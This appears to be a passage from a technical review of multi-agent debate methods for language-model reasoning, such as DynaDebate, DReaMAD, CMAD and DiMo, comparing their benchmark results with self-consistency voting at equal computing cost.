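Two agents with different reasoning methods can still approach an equation the same way, for example by completing the square. *DynaDebate* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by having a model plan several solutions before the debate starts.

1. A planning agent reads the question and lists up to three ways to solve it. Its prompt tells it to leave out plans that differ only in notation and not to invent extra ones to fill the list.
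2. The software deals the plans out to three agents in turn. If there are only two plans, the first and third agents share one, which gives a check against random slips.
3. Each agent follows its plan and writes out every step.
4. If the agents disagree, a verification agent writes and runs a program, or uses a search engine, and reports what it finds.
5. The agents read this report and each other's solutions. They look for wrong steps, and for steps that don't follow from the one before, and then answer again. A vote decides.

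In one printed example, the problem is to find how many different values 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 + 1 can have if you may add parentheses but not reorder anything. The four possible values are 121, 122, 126 and 144. The easiest to miss is 122, which comes from 2 × (3 × 4 × 5 + 1). In an ordinary debate, the three agents first answered two, two and three. After reading each other's work, they all answered three, and none had found 122.

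DynaDebate's planning agent proposed drawing every possible grouping as a tree, building up the results from shorter pieces of the expression, and inspecting the order of operations by hand. The agents using these methods answered four, three and two, respectively. In the second round, the agent working by hand accepted 122, which the agent using trees had found, and changed its answer to four. The agent working from shorter pieces moved from three to two, further from the truth, but the vote for four was right.

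Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B. The table shows some of the results for Qwen, including those for versions of DynaDebate with one part removed. MATH500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH.

| Accuracy (%), Qwen3-8B | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 81.6 | 16.7 | 79.0 |
| Ordinary debate | 79.0 | 26.7 | 72.9 |
| DMAD | 79.6 | 20.0 | not run |
| DynaDebate | 83.8 | 36.7 | 83.0 |
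| Without separate plans | 81.4 | 16.7 | 80.7 |
| Without step-by-step checking | 79.4 | 30.0 | 83.0 |
| Without the verification agent | 81.8 | 23.3 | 80.0 |

DynaDebate solved 11 of the 30 AIME problems. With two or four agents, or with one or three rounds, it solved seven or eight, about as many as ordinary debate. Luck probably accounts for part of its lead. With GPT-4o-mini, ordinary debate solved six AIME problems to DynaDebate's four, and DynaDebate's lead over self-consistency on MATH500 was only four problems.

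Li and colleagues tested the effect of removing parts of their system on five benchmarks, with 1,160 questions in total. Small differences on a single benchmark are weak evidence, so the results here are added across all five. The system answered 28 fewer questions correctly without the separate plans, 29 fewer without the step-by-step checking, and 23 fewer without the verification agent. The plans therefore seem to help, but no more than the checks do.

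On MATH500, giving agents separate plans didn't improve the first-round vote, which scored 81.4% with the plans and 81.6% without them. In the second round, DynaDebate rose to 83.8% while ordinary debate fell to 79.0%. A possible explanation is that separate plans make it more likely that at least one agent is right, but this doesn't improve the vote until the other agents recognise the right answer.

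Li and colleagues also compared the wording and the individual steps of the agents' solutions, and found that both differed more in DynaDebate than in ordinary debate. But both measures compare text, so two agents that describe the same step in different words count as reasoning differently.

### Prompts that agents write for themselves

A plan made in advance can't help much if debate then favours whichever answer was most popular at the start. *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Oh, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) studied this in games where the best move can be worked out mathematically. In its simplest version of Nim, players take turns removing one to three items from a pile of 31, and whoever takes the last item wins. The right first move is to take three, because a player who always leaves a multiple of four will win.

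The researchers estimated how often a model chose each move by asking it 20 times. In a related game, any move that a model chose more than half the time became still more common after three rounds of debate, whether it was right or wrong. They describe this with a simple model of two agents. If the agents agree on a move, they keep it. If they disagree, a move wins with the probability it had before the debate:

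p(next round) = p² + 2p(1 − p)p₀

Here p is the move's current probability and p₀ is its starting probability. If the right move starts at 40%, its probability falls to 35% after one round and 26% after three. In Choi and colleagues' model, it would stay at 40% on average. Oh and colleagues report a close fit to their data, but the formula works only for a choice between two moves. With three equally likely moves, the new probabilities add up to 7/9 instead of 1.

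The proposed remedy, DReaMAD, has two stages. First, the model restates the rules of the game, works out a general strategy and uses it to write a better prompt. Then each agent writes its own version of the prompt, so that the agents approach the position from different angles. An ordinary debate of up to three rounds follows.

Much of the improvement came from the first stage. Without any debate, it raised the share of best moves from about 43% to 52%, averaged over five models and four games. This is the gain of 9.5 percentage points reported in the paper's abstract, and it does not come from differences between agents. Asking only for step-by-step reasoning raised the share to 46%. The first stage helped least reliably in Chomp, which has no known general winning formula, presumably because the models had no strategy to recall.

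To test the second stage separately, Oh and colleagues compared two agents that shared one improved prompt with two that each wrote their own. The pairs played four versions of the games against GPT-4o, 50 times each, and the agents with different prompts won more often. This is a cleaner test of diversity than most because both pairs had gone through the strategy stage. It doesn't show whether the agents needed to debate, since the researchers didn't test having agents with different prompts simply vote on a move.

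The advantage was less clear outside games. On AIME 2024, DReaMAD raised the accuracy of o3-mini from 72.0% to 82.7%, but its results overlapped with those of self-consistency. On common-sense questions, GPT-4o scored 83.9% with DReaMAD and 84.8% with self-consistency. Oh and colleagues did not give the methods equal computation, and DReaMAD needs several extra calls to write its prompts.

On four versions of Nim, DReaMAD brought Qwen3-4B without its built-in long reasoning to 97.9% of the performance the same model achieved with long reasoning. This is useful for models that can't reason at length. It also suggests that DReaMAD does some of what current reasoning models already do by themselves, so the gains might be smaller for them.

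### A model trained to write strategies

DynaDebate and DReaMAD both rely on a prompt to produce good alternatives. In *Unfixing the Mental Set*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead train a model to write them. Each agent must follow one of these written strategies in the first round. The "early-stage reasoning freedom" in the paper's subtitle belongs to the model that writes the strategies, which can propose anything that might solve the question.

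These strategies can be specific to the question, unlike DMAD's methods. The agents follow them only in the first round and then work from the shared history, whereas DMAD's agents keep their methods throughout.

Training uses the debates themselves, without an answer key.

1. The strategy writer proposes three strategies for a question, and three agents debate it for two rounds.
2. The majority answer at the end counts as correct for the purpose of training.
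3. The software keeps the solutions that reached this answer and discards those too similar to a solution it has already kept.
4. A model checks that each remaining strategy matches the solution and rewrites it if necessary.
5. The strategy writer trains on these strategies. The whole process can then start again.

Wu and colleagues tested the method, which they call CMAD, with four models on MATH, GSM8K and GPQA. CMAD had the highest score in all twelve comparisons and beat DMAD by 1.2 to 3.8 percentage points. On MATH with GPT-4o-mini, for example, CMAD scored 74.5%, DMAD 71.5% and ordinary debate 70.6%.

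They then changed how they selected the training examples. The first row below replaces the strategy writer with the fixed methods of DMAD.

| Accuracy (%) | GPT-4o-mini, MATH | GPT-4o-mini, GPQA | Llama-3-8B, MATH | Llama-3-8B, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed methods | 70.6 | 42.1 | 32.1 | 29.2 |
| Trained on all strategies | 70.2 | 40.3 | 30.6 | 28.6 |
| Selected by majority answer only | 71.0 | 41.7 | 30.8 | 30.0 |
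| Selected for variety only | 71.8 | 41.2 | 31.2 | 29.4 |
| Selected by both | 74.5 | 44.3 | 33.3 | 31.9 |

A writer trained on all its own strategies did slightly worse than the fixed methods, so letting a model invent strategies did not help by itself. Each selection rule helped little alone, but the two together added two to four points. After five rounds of training, CMAD reached 76.8% on MATH with GPT-4o-mini. Variety mattered more as training continued. Without the rule for variety, accuracy stopped improving after the first round and eventually fell below that of the fixed methods.

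This is some of the best evidence that diversity helps, although it concerns variety among training examples, which is not quite the same as variety among agents in a debate. The rule as printed also cannot be the one the software used. It compares a similarity score with a threshold, and the best threshold was about 1.2, but the similarity formula can never give more than 1. The rule would therefore accept every solution or reject every solution after the first, depending on which way the comparison runs.

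The method also trains a model, unlike the rival methods. Wu and colleagues do not say that they kept the training questions separate from the test questions. Practice on the test questions could help the strategy writer even without an answer key. They also did not compare CMAD with self-consistency, so the experiment can't show how well a simple vote would have done with the same amount of computation.

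### Different jobs

Agents can also differ in what they do with a solution. DiMo, the system in *Unleashing Diverse Thinking Modes in LLMs through Multi-Agent Collaboration* (He and Feng, 2025), uses four agents with different roles. It has two "thinking modes", but the type of task determines the mode, so all four agents use the same mode on a given question.

DiMo uses the logical mode for mathematics. One agent writes a solution, a second checks every step, a third rewrites only the steps with mistakes, and a fourth accepts the result or sends it back. DiMo uses the divergent mode for common-sense questions. One agent answers, a second looks for gaps, a third supplies relevant facts, and a fourth sets out a line of argument. The first agent then revises its answer, and the others discuss whether to accept it.

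An example from GSM-hard, a version of GSM8K with awkwardly large numbers, shows the logical mode. Raymond has 973,054 jewels, Aaron has five more than half of that, and Siobhan has two fewer than Aaron. The first agent halved the number incorrectly and got 485,530 for Siobhan. The second agent noticed the mistake, the third corrected the division, and the fourth accepted 486,530. The method was right from the start, so the agents only needed to check the arithmetic, which a calculator could also have done, rather than find another way to solve the problem.

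On GSM-hard, Llama-3-8B scored 44.7% with step-by-step reasoning, 34.6% with ordinary debate and 71.4% with DiMo. The larger Qwen-2.5-32B scored 72.4%, 60.9% and 84.1% with the same three methods. DiMo did less well on some common-sense benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Qwen scored 93.0% with a plain answer and 90.5% with DiMo.

He and Feng conclude that different tasks need different modes. When they used the divergent mode for GSM-hard, accuracy fell from 71.4% to 57.2%. But the logical mode also asks the first agent for a full step-by-step solution, which is known to help with arithmetic, so the modes differ in more than how the agents interact. They do not report using the logical mode on common-sense questions, which they would need to do to show that the divergent mode suits those questions better. They also did not test four agents with the same role, so it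 isn't clear how much the division of labour contributed.

The DiMo paper describes its comparisons as having the same token budget for each question, but the methods used very different numbers of tokens. For a common-sense question, Llama used 430 tokens with step-by-step reasoning and 19,300 with DiMo, about 45 times as many. For a GSM8K question, it used 369 and 1,929, about five times as many. A vote among 45 step-by-step answers, or even five, would have been a stronger baseline than a single answer.

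Two later designs change the roles in opposite ways. *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes a system that has the agents draft a proposal for every role, evaluates the proposals and gives each role to a suitable agent. This adds computation to a procedure that already needs a lot of it. Liang and Zheng (2026), in *Mixture of Debaters*, put the debating personas into small modules inside a single model, so no agents have to exchange messages. They report higher accuracy than conventional multi-agent systems on benchmarks that include images, with 87% fewer tokens. If that result holds up elsewhere, much of the computation used in debate may be avoidable.

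### Passing on the disagreements

Differences between agents can disappear as they read each other's work, so using different models may not be enough to keep their ideas varied. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes debates on creative tasks between five models from different families. On two benchmarks, separate debates produced more similar results than separate votes among the same models, with diversity scores of 3.29 compared with 3.41 on one and 2.63 compared with 2.89 on the other. A modified form of debate raised the scores to 3.91 and 3.08 with about the same quality.

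*Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents Diversity-Aware Retention, a method that intervenes between rounds. It controls which of the agents' first answers the other agents read, but doesn't change the answers themselves.

1. The agents answer separately. The software finds the majority answer and calculates an uncertainty score for each response from the probabilities that the model assigned to its words.
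2. Another language model acts as a filter. It reads the responses and lists the numbers of those that disagree most with each other and with the majority.
3. The software forwards the listed responses unchanged, along with their uncertainty scores and the majority answer. If the filter lists none, the software forwards everything.
4. The agents answer again, and the process repeats.

In one published example, two agents answered an arithmetic question with 117 and the third gave the correct answer, 124. In ordinary debate, the group stayed with 117. With the filter, the two agents who had answered 117 saw the third agent's solution but not each other's, and the group switched to 124.

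The question about parentheses shows how this approach differs from DynaDebate. Nguyen and colleagues did not test that question, but suppose their method had received the ordinary debate's first answers of two, two and three. The filter would pass the answer of three to the agents that had said two, and they might well accept it because it includes a value they had missed. The group would still be wrong, since no agent had found the fourth value, 122. DynaDebate found it by making one agent try a plan that lists every grouping. If the first answers had been three, three and four, the filter would have been more useful, because one agent already had the right answer and the others only needed to consider it.

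Nguyen and colleagues tested four small models on six benchmarks, with four agents and two rounds of revision. The table gives the averages.

| Average accuracy (%) | One answer | Vote | Ordinary debate | Diversity-Aware Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 49.9 | 52.9 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4 | 61.4 | 54.3 | 64.0 |
| Falcon3-7B | 58.3 | 73.3 | 72.2 | 74.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 63.1 | 68.5 | 68.9 | 71.1 |

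The new method had the highest average with every model, but the comparison with the vote is uneven. The vote used four answers, while two rounds of debate require twelve, plus filtering. The researchers also reported whichever debate round scored better, which favours debate.

The most useful ablation reverses the main idea. Instead of keeping the responses that disagree, the filter keeps the ones that are similar.

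| Accuracy (%) | Qwen-1.5B, arithmetic | Qwen-1.5B, logic | Qwen-3B, arithmetic | Qwen-3B, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 63.7 | 33.9 | 46.3 | 38.6 |
| Filter keeps similar responses | 68.0 | 35.7 | 73.0 | 42.3 |
| Filter keeps disagreeing responses | 74.7 | 36.2 | 79.7 | 43.4 |

About 70% of the improvement, averaged over the four columns, remained when the filter was reversed. Keeping disagreements was still better in every column, but on logic the difference was about a point or less, and on arithmetic the 3B model's scores varied by five or six points between runs. Most of the improvement may have come from the shorter messages, the uncertainty scores or the note about the majority.

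The smaller Qwen model's results are another reason to doubt that filtering was responsible for the gains. On arithmetic, its filter removed only 8% of the messages, yet accuracy rose by 11 points. Adding the uncertainty scores to an ordinary debate, with no filter, raised accuracy by 6 points.

Nguyen and colleagues justify the filter with the formula for the number of independent votes, which shows that similar answers add little but not that removing them helps. Four answers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.6 independent answers, and three are worth 1.5. A filter can help only if it picks responses that are better or less alike than the rest, or if the agents reason better when they have less to read. Like the selection method of Zhu and colleagues, the filter can also work against a correct majority.

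### Reasoning, tools or extra answers

In the benchmark tables, these methods usually beat ordinary debate, and accuracy usually fell when researchers removed the source of diversity but left most of the system in place. Both results favour making agents reason differently, but the rival methods may not always have been tested fairly. DMAD beat ordinary debate in 11 of 12 comparisons in Wu and colleagues' experiments, but lost six of eight in Li and colleagues' experiments. Li and colleagues also report that GPT-4o-mini scored 93% on GSM8K with one answer and only 83% with self-consistency. Voting should not lower accuracy that much on easy word problems, so something probably went wrong with that baseline.

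Tools explain part of DynaDebate's success. When Li and colleagues gave a single Qwen3-8B agent a code interpreter, it scored 77.2% on MATH500, slightly lower than without the interpreter, so access to code was not enough. DynaDebate without its verification agent scored 81.8%, only one problem ahead of self-consistency. The full system's clear lead over self-consistency came from combining the tool with the debate. On 300 MMLU questions, a single agent with a search engine came within five questions of the full system.

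Extra answers are harder to rule out as an explanation, because none of the five main papers compares its method with a vote that uses the same number of tokens. DynaDebate used about 18,100 tokens per MATH500 problem, while three plain answers used about 3,000. That many tokens would have been enough for a vote among roughly eighteen plain answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* makes such comparisons for personas, temperatures and mixed models, but not for these newer methods.

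A more decisive experiment would give the agents in some groups separate plans and let other groups work as usual. Half of each kind would debate, and the other half would use their remaining tokens to generate more first answers and then vote. All groups would have the same tools and the same total number of tokens. This could separate the value of different reasoning from the value of discussion. The experiment would also need current reasoning models, because most of the evidence comes from small or older models.

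## Comparisons at equal computing cost

A debate between three agents over three rounds produces nine answers, if the separate first answers count as round one. Debate may therefore do better than a single answer because the agents read each other's work or because they make nine attempts instead of one. Voting on independent answers, known as self-consistency, already raises accuracy, so debate is usually compared with self-consistency using nine samples to measure the effect of reading other agents' work. For three-round debates with five or seven agents, the equivalent number of samples is 15 or 21.

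### What counts as equal

Even with equal numbers of answers, debate costs more, because the agents also have to read. Suppose a question takes 100 tokens and an answer takes 300. Nine independent answers use 9 × 400 = 3,600 tokens. In the debate, each of the three agents reads two other answers in both of the later rounds, which adds 12 × 300 = 3,600 tokens. The same tokens would pay for 18 independent answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a general formula for K agents and T rounds:

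equivalent samples = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here r is the answer's share of the tokens in one question and answer, which is 0.75 in the example. The formula assumes that agents read only the previous round. If they reread everything from the start, the example debate uses as many tokens as 29 samples. Both figures count tokens read and tokens written equally, although providers usually charge less for the tokens a model reads.

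The two sides don't always need equal computation. If debate loses to a method that uses less, giving that method more would hardly have helped debate. But a win counts in debate's favour only if the other method was allowed at least as much computation. In the experiments of Choi and colleagues, the vote used the debaters' own first answers, so it took less computation than the debate. The vote's higher average is therefore good evidence against debate in those tests.

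Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also audited nine published studies of debate and other multi-agent systems. The systems beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those leads disappeared when the baseline could sample several answers. The multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average than baselines with several samples or a matched budget.

### Earlier comparisons

Huang and colleagues (2023) compared debate with self-consistency on GSM8K, using the same number of answers for each, and found no advantage for debate. In *Should we be going MAD?* (2023), Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to compare three kinds of debate with other methods on seven sets of questions. No method did best on all seven, and debate did not reliably beat self-consistency.

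The results depended heavily on the settings. The debate format of Liang and colleagues, in which one agent must disagree with the other, was the worst method on a set of US medical licensing questions at first, but became the best when the prompt told the agents to agree 90% of the time. On trick questions, stronger disagreement worked better. Smit and colleagues took this as a sign that debate is hard to tune rather than inherently worse. However, they chose the 90% setting using a subset of the same medical questions, which may have helped it rank first.

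*Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) compared methods under a token budget. According to *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026), that budget counted both input and output tokens and limited each method to 20 queries or 10,000 tokens. Self-consistency outperformed debate, and giving debate a larger budget often made it less accurate.

Other researchers thought the problem was using copies of one model. In *Diversity of Thought Elicits Stronger Reasoning Capabilities in Multi-Agent Debate Frameworks* (Hegazy, 2024), a debate between Gemini-Pro, Mixtral and PaLM 2-M reached 91% on GSM8K after four rounds, while three copies of Gemini-Pro reached 82%. This suggests that the choice of models mattered, but it doesn't show that the models needed to debate, because both groups did.

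In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models, allowing about six model calls per question. None of the methods beat a single step-by-step answer in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. The original method of Du and colleagues did better than the single answer in 5 combinations, the same in 16 and worse in 15. Self-consistency usually did better than either debate or a single answer.

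Some of these losses may come from the wording of the prompts. The debates used their original prompts, while the single agent was told "Let's think step by step". With GPT-4o-mini, that instruction alone raised the single agent's MMLU score from 65.3% to 80.7%, while ordinary debate scored 74.7%. Debate did better than self-consistency in some comparisons, such as on MATH, where it scored 75.4% and self-consistency scored 74.0%.

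Zhang and colleagues recommended mixing models. All five debate methods improved when each agent picked a model at random from a pool. As with Hegazy's result, the next step was to compare the mixed debates with votes by the same models.

### Nine answers each

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, made that comparison in September 2026 as part of a much larger study. They tested 23 open-weight models from 11 developers, ranging from 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters, in more than 5,500 runs. They chose mostly small models because these still make enough mistakes for debate to correct.

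The five tasks were 100 arithmetic problems, 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, and biographies of 40 computer scientists. The debates in the table had three agents and three rounds, and the vote used nine independent answers from the same model. The last column is for debates in which each agent had a different persona.

| Accuracy (%), average of 23 models | One agent | Debate | Nine-sample vote | Debate with personas |
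|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 | 90.0 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 | 88.5 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 75.2 |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 | 73.9 |
| Average | 80.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 | 81.9 |

Debate and voting each scored four points higher than a single agent on average. The difference between them was too large to attribute to chance only on common-sense questions, where voting scored 2.3 points higher. Agents wrote about the same number of tokens under both methods, but in debate they also read each other's answers, so debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long.

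Debate's lead over a single agent may be somewhat inflated. The published prompts have the single agent double-check its answer, which can lower accuracy, as Huang and colleagues found. One small model, Llama-3.2-3B, got 17% of the four-option exam questions right on its own, below the 25% expected from guessing. This possible inflation doesn't affect the comparison between debate and voting.

Results also varied widely between models. On the word problems, voting did better than debate for 14 models, worse for five, and the same for four. Debate matched voting on average mainly because it led by 15 points with Mistral-7B and by four to seven points with three Qwen3.5 models. For all four, the nine-sample vote scored lower than the single agent. That is unusual on such easy problems, so a fault in the voting runs could explain part of debate's good result.

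For the biographies, other models checked each claim against a reference article. Of the claims they could verify, 54.6% were correct for a single agent, 55.6% for debate and 64.6% for nine independent biographies. The last figure pools claims from all nine texts, while the debate figure pools claims from three. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that pooling produced part of the lead. A reader also couldn't use a pool of nine biographies as an answer, so this result is weak evidence about which method produces better biographies.

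### Corrections that don't beat a vote

During debate, agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%, counting each agent on each problem as a separate case. In Choi and colleagues' model, the two kinds of change would cancel out on average. When the first-round majority was wrong, debates between copies of one model overturned it 42.9% of the time, and debates between different models 63.7%.

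These corrections were not enough to beat voting, for two reasons. If two of three agents are right at the start, correcting the third doesn't change the result of the vote. And nine independent answers can outvote many of the same mistakes.

Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange. In ten mixed teams, a vote on the first answers scored 84.6%, and a vote after one exchange scored 87.2%. Over the next three rounds, the score stayed between 87.0% and 87.5%. The nine-answer comparison therefore includes a third round of debate that barely changes the score. Ferreira and colleagues did not compare a six-answer debate with a six-sample vote. Debate might have compared better there than at nine answers, but probably only slightly, since a vote loses little accuracy when it has six samples instead of nine.

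Debate helps on some questions and hurts on others, so a system might do best by debating only the questions where it helps. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) describes an attempt to identify those questions from three initial votes. Debate did only slightly better than voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. The method could identify questions where debate was safe, but not those where it was useful.

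### The persona ladder

In the table above, the most varied personas lowered the average from 84.4% to 81.9%, although they should help most if variety among agents makes debate work. This could mean that very different agents fail to understand one another, or that personas do harm regardless of how different they are. To find out which, Ferreira and colleagues arranged teams of personas in order from nearly identical to very different.

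The researchers started with 50 deliberately odd personas, such as a dread pirate captain, a Soviet-era bureaucrat and a hermetic alchemist. Each model represented the persona descriptions internally as lists of numbers, and the researchers measured how similar these lists were. They then scored each team by the determinant of its table of similarities, which is near 0 when the personas are almost the same and reaches 1 when they have nothing in common. For two personas with similarity s, the score is 1 − s², so a similarity of 0.99 would give 0.02 and a similarity of 0.5 would give 0.75.

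Choosing three personas from 50 gives 19,600 possible teams. For each model, the researchers ranked all the teams by score and picked 11, ranging from the lowest score to the highest. The table compares the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring teams with debate that used no personas.

| Change in accuracy (points) | GSM8K | MMLU | Common sense | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical personas | −4.3 | −4.2 | −7.3 | −7.1 |
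| Most varied personas | −2.7 | −1.3 | −4.4 | −3.8 |

Nearly identical personas did the most harm, and the most varied ones recovered between 37% and 69% of the loss, so variety did not cause it. Ferreira and colleagues call the loss a "persona tax" and argue that playing any role takes up capacity that a small model needs to answer the question. Stronger models lost less, which fits this explanation.

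They also suggest that similar personas lead all the agents to make the same mistakes, while varied personas lead them to make different ones. Their own data don't support this very well, because moving up the ladder didn't change how much the agents' first answers disagreed. Agents whose mistakes differed more should also have disagreed more.

Alternatively, the content of the personas may have mattered more than their similarity. The effects of individual personas differed by as much as 21 points, and a team of three similar personas can easily consist of three bad ones. The results also provide little evidence about ordinary roles, such as the professions that gave Du and colleagues a small gain on exam questions. Ferreira and colleagues also wrote 50 milder personas but used them only for early calibration.

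Votes among answers generated at several temperatures scored at most 0.4 points lower than votes among answers generated at a single temperature, a difference within the range of chance.

### Different models, same budget

The most direct test of the advice to mix models had 80 teams of three different models debate for three rounds. For comparison, the same three models also gave three independent answers each, and a vote decided among the nine. The test also included smaller numbers of two-model and four-model teams, each using one of its models twice. The four-model teams produced 15 answers instead of nine.

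| Accuracy (%) | Debate | Vote by the same models | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models | 88.4 | 89.4 | −1.04 |
| Two models, stronger one twice | 83.0 | 85.7 | −2.68 |
| Two models, weaker one twice | 79.8 | 81.4 | −1.63 |
| Four models, strongest one twice | 91.9 | 91.8 | +0.04 |
| Four models, weakest one twice | 90.5 | 90.0 | +0.56 |

For the three-model teams, the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.61 to −0.52 points, so the deficit is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The deficit was 0.93 points on a second set of questions, and it grew to 1.35 points when the vote gave more weight to the more accurate models.

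Debate did better in a few cases. Teams of three strong models scored 0.44 points higher with debate than with voting. Four-model teams that used the weakest model twice gained 2.8 points from debate on the exam questions. With so many combinations of teams and tasks, a few such results could appear by chance, but they could also mean debate works better when most agents are strong.

Mixing models often helped even without debate. In 19 combinations of team and task, debate between weak or middling models beat the team's best member by at least ten points. In those cases, debate improved on the best member by 13.5 points on average, while the vote improved on it by 16.4. The gains found by Hegazy and by Zhang and colleagues may therefore have come from using several models rather than from debate.

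A mixed team does not always outperform several copies of its best model. *M3MAD-Bench* (Li et al.) found that ordinary debates between different models averaged 72.9% on three text benchmarks, the same as debates between copies of the best one.

### Answers lost to a full context window

In the study by Ferreira and colleagues, debate at first appeared to do worse than it had. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a debate's history grows with every round. Reasoning models can write tens of thousands of tokens per turn, and for five of them the history sometimes filled the window and left no room for an answer. The scoring program marked these empty responses as wrong.

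Across all models, debate trailed voting by 1.84 points, almost entirely because of missing answers. With Qwen3.5-27B, 93% to 100% of the final answers were empty in seven-agent debates on three of the tasks. When the researchers repeated the affected runs with a window of 131,000 tokens, the gap shrank to 0.06 points.

On GPQA, a similar mistake had favoured debate. The software limited eight reasoning models to 4,096 tokens of thought because it did not recognise their names. Independent answers often ran out of tokens before reaching a conclusion, but debaters could start from another agent's answer in later rounds. Debate led by 3.2 points under this limit. With the limit raised to 40,960 tokens, debate scored 54.3% and the vote 54.9%.

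Some of the other scores may still contain errors of this kind. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Qwen3.5-27B scored 78% alone, 70% with a vote and 53% with debate. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B scored 72% alone and 61% with a vote. Drops this large look more like the result of missing or cut-off answers than of debate or voting. Anyone comparing the two methods has to check for empty answers before interpreting a difference of one or two points.

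A limited context window is also a constraint if a system can't get a larger one. In *Think More or Read More?*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) model the room left for reasoning as the window minus the question, the other agents' messages and a small overhead. Suppose the window holds 2,000 tokens, the question takes 200 and each message takes 300. Ignoring the overhead, a single agent has 1,800 tokens for reasoning, an agent in a group of three has 1,200, and an agent in a group of six has 300. Adding agents brings more votes but can leave each agent too little room to solve the problem.

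One study tested five open models on four reasoning tasks, varying the size of the context window and the number of agents. Self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings, and debate was clearly ahead in only 0.5%. The difference nearly disappeared when the context window was large, so the 93% figure overstates the case against debate for current models with very large windows.

### When time is the budget

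*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) reached a more favourable conclusion by measuring computation as estimated processing time. A chip can process the text a model reads in parallel, but the model has to write its answer one token at a time. Reading other agents' answers therefore takes little time, even though it uses many tokens. This measure suits people who run models on their own hardware. People who pay by the token may reach a different conclusion from the same experiment.

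The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. Besides debate and self-consistency, they included mixture-of-agents, in which several copies of a model write answers, further copies read these and write improved ones, and a final copy combines the results. Unlike debaters, the copies don't carry the whole history from round to round.

| Method | Best setting | Accuracy (%) |
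|---|---|---|
| Single step-by-step answer | One answer | 64.3 |
| Self-consistency | Ten answers | 68.7 |
| Debate | Four agents, two rounds | 70.0 |
| Mixture-of-agents | Five models, four layers | 71.4 |

Debate beat self-consistency by 13 questions out of 1,000, or 1.3 points, while each score has a margin of error of about three points. Both methods were tested on the same questions, so the difference is probably more certain than those margins suggest, but Wunderlich and colleagues do not report a statistical test of it. They also used those questions to choose the best setting for each method. They could vary the number of agents and rounds for debate but only the number of samples for self-consistency, so debate had more chances to get a high score by luck.

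The pattern across settings agrees with the other studies. Two rounds of debate were enough, and using more than four agents lowered accuracy. The researchers recommend self-consistency when the available computation is at most three times what a single answer requires.

In an experiment with a different open-weight model, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that debate scored 1.5 points lower than self-consistency on MMLU-Pro when both used the same number of tokens. Mixture-of-agents did not beat self-consistency either. The two studies also measured computation differently, so their results don't contradict each other. In both, the difference between debate and voting is small.

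### When the task is finding errors

The other defence of debate is that its poor results come from the way most debates are set up. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, argue that agents will mislead when they compete to win and drop useful objections when they seek agreement. In their alternative, ColMAD, two different models are asked to help a judge find the truth.

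The main test of the method was error detection, where a model has to decide whether another model's answer contains a mistake. If the two debaters agree at the start, there is no debate. Otherwise, each adds evidence the other has missed, accepts the other's correct points and looks for weaknesses in its own claims. The software checks that quotations match the original text. One of the debaters then acts as judge.

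The main measure was the F2 score, which combines precision (P), the share of reported errors that are real, with recall (R), the share of real errors that the system reports:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

The formula gives more weight to recall, so missing an error lowers the score more than raising a false alarm does. Over ten runs, GPT-4o-mini alone averaged 81.0 and Llama-3.1-70B alone averaged 77.3. The two models together in ColMAD averaged 83.5 with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 83.1 with Llama as judge. Voting over repeated answers from both models levelled off at about 82, even with 28 calls. ColMAD also beat self-consistency when both used about 14,700 tokens.

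This is evidence that discussion can improve on a vote with the same amount of computing, but the choice of measure makes the gain look larger. In a single run with GPT-4o-mini as judge, ColMAD beat GPT-4o-mini alone by 4.1 points on F2. On F1, which gives precision and recall equal weight, it led by only 1.4 points and scored about the same as ordinary consensus-seeking debate. When checking mathematics problems, the published scores imply that ColMAD caught every error, but more than a third of the errors it reported were false alarms. That may be acceptable if a person checks every report, but less so if the system acts on its own.

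Performance also depended on the partner. GPT-4o-mini averaged 79.4 in ColMAD when paired with the weaker Mistral-Small, lower than it did alone. This fits Chen and colleagues' explanation that debate helps when two models have similar ability but different strengths.

The advantage did not clearly extend to mathematics. With Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B as debaters and 16 calls per question, ColMAD scored 90.6% on GSM8K, while Qwen alone scored 90.8%. On the AIME, ColMAD solved six of 30 problems and Qwen solved four. The largest effect was on harmful requests. With eight calls, 0.3% of attempts to get a harmful answer succeeded against ColMAD, compared with 15.3% against Llama alone.

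### Reasoning methods remain untested

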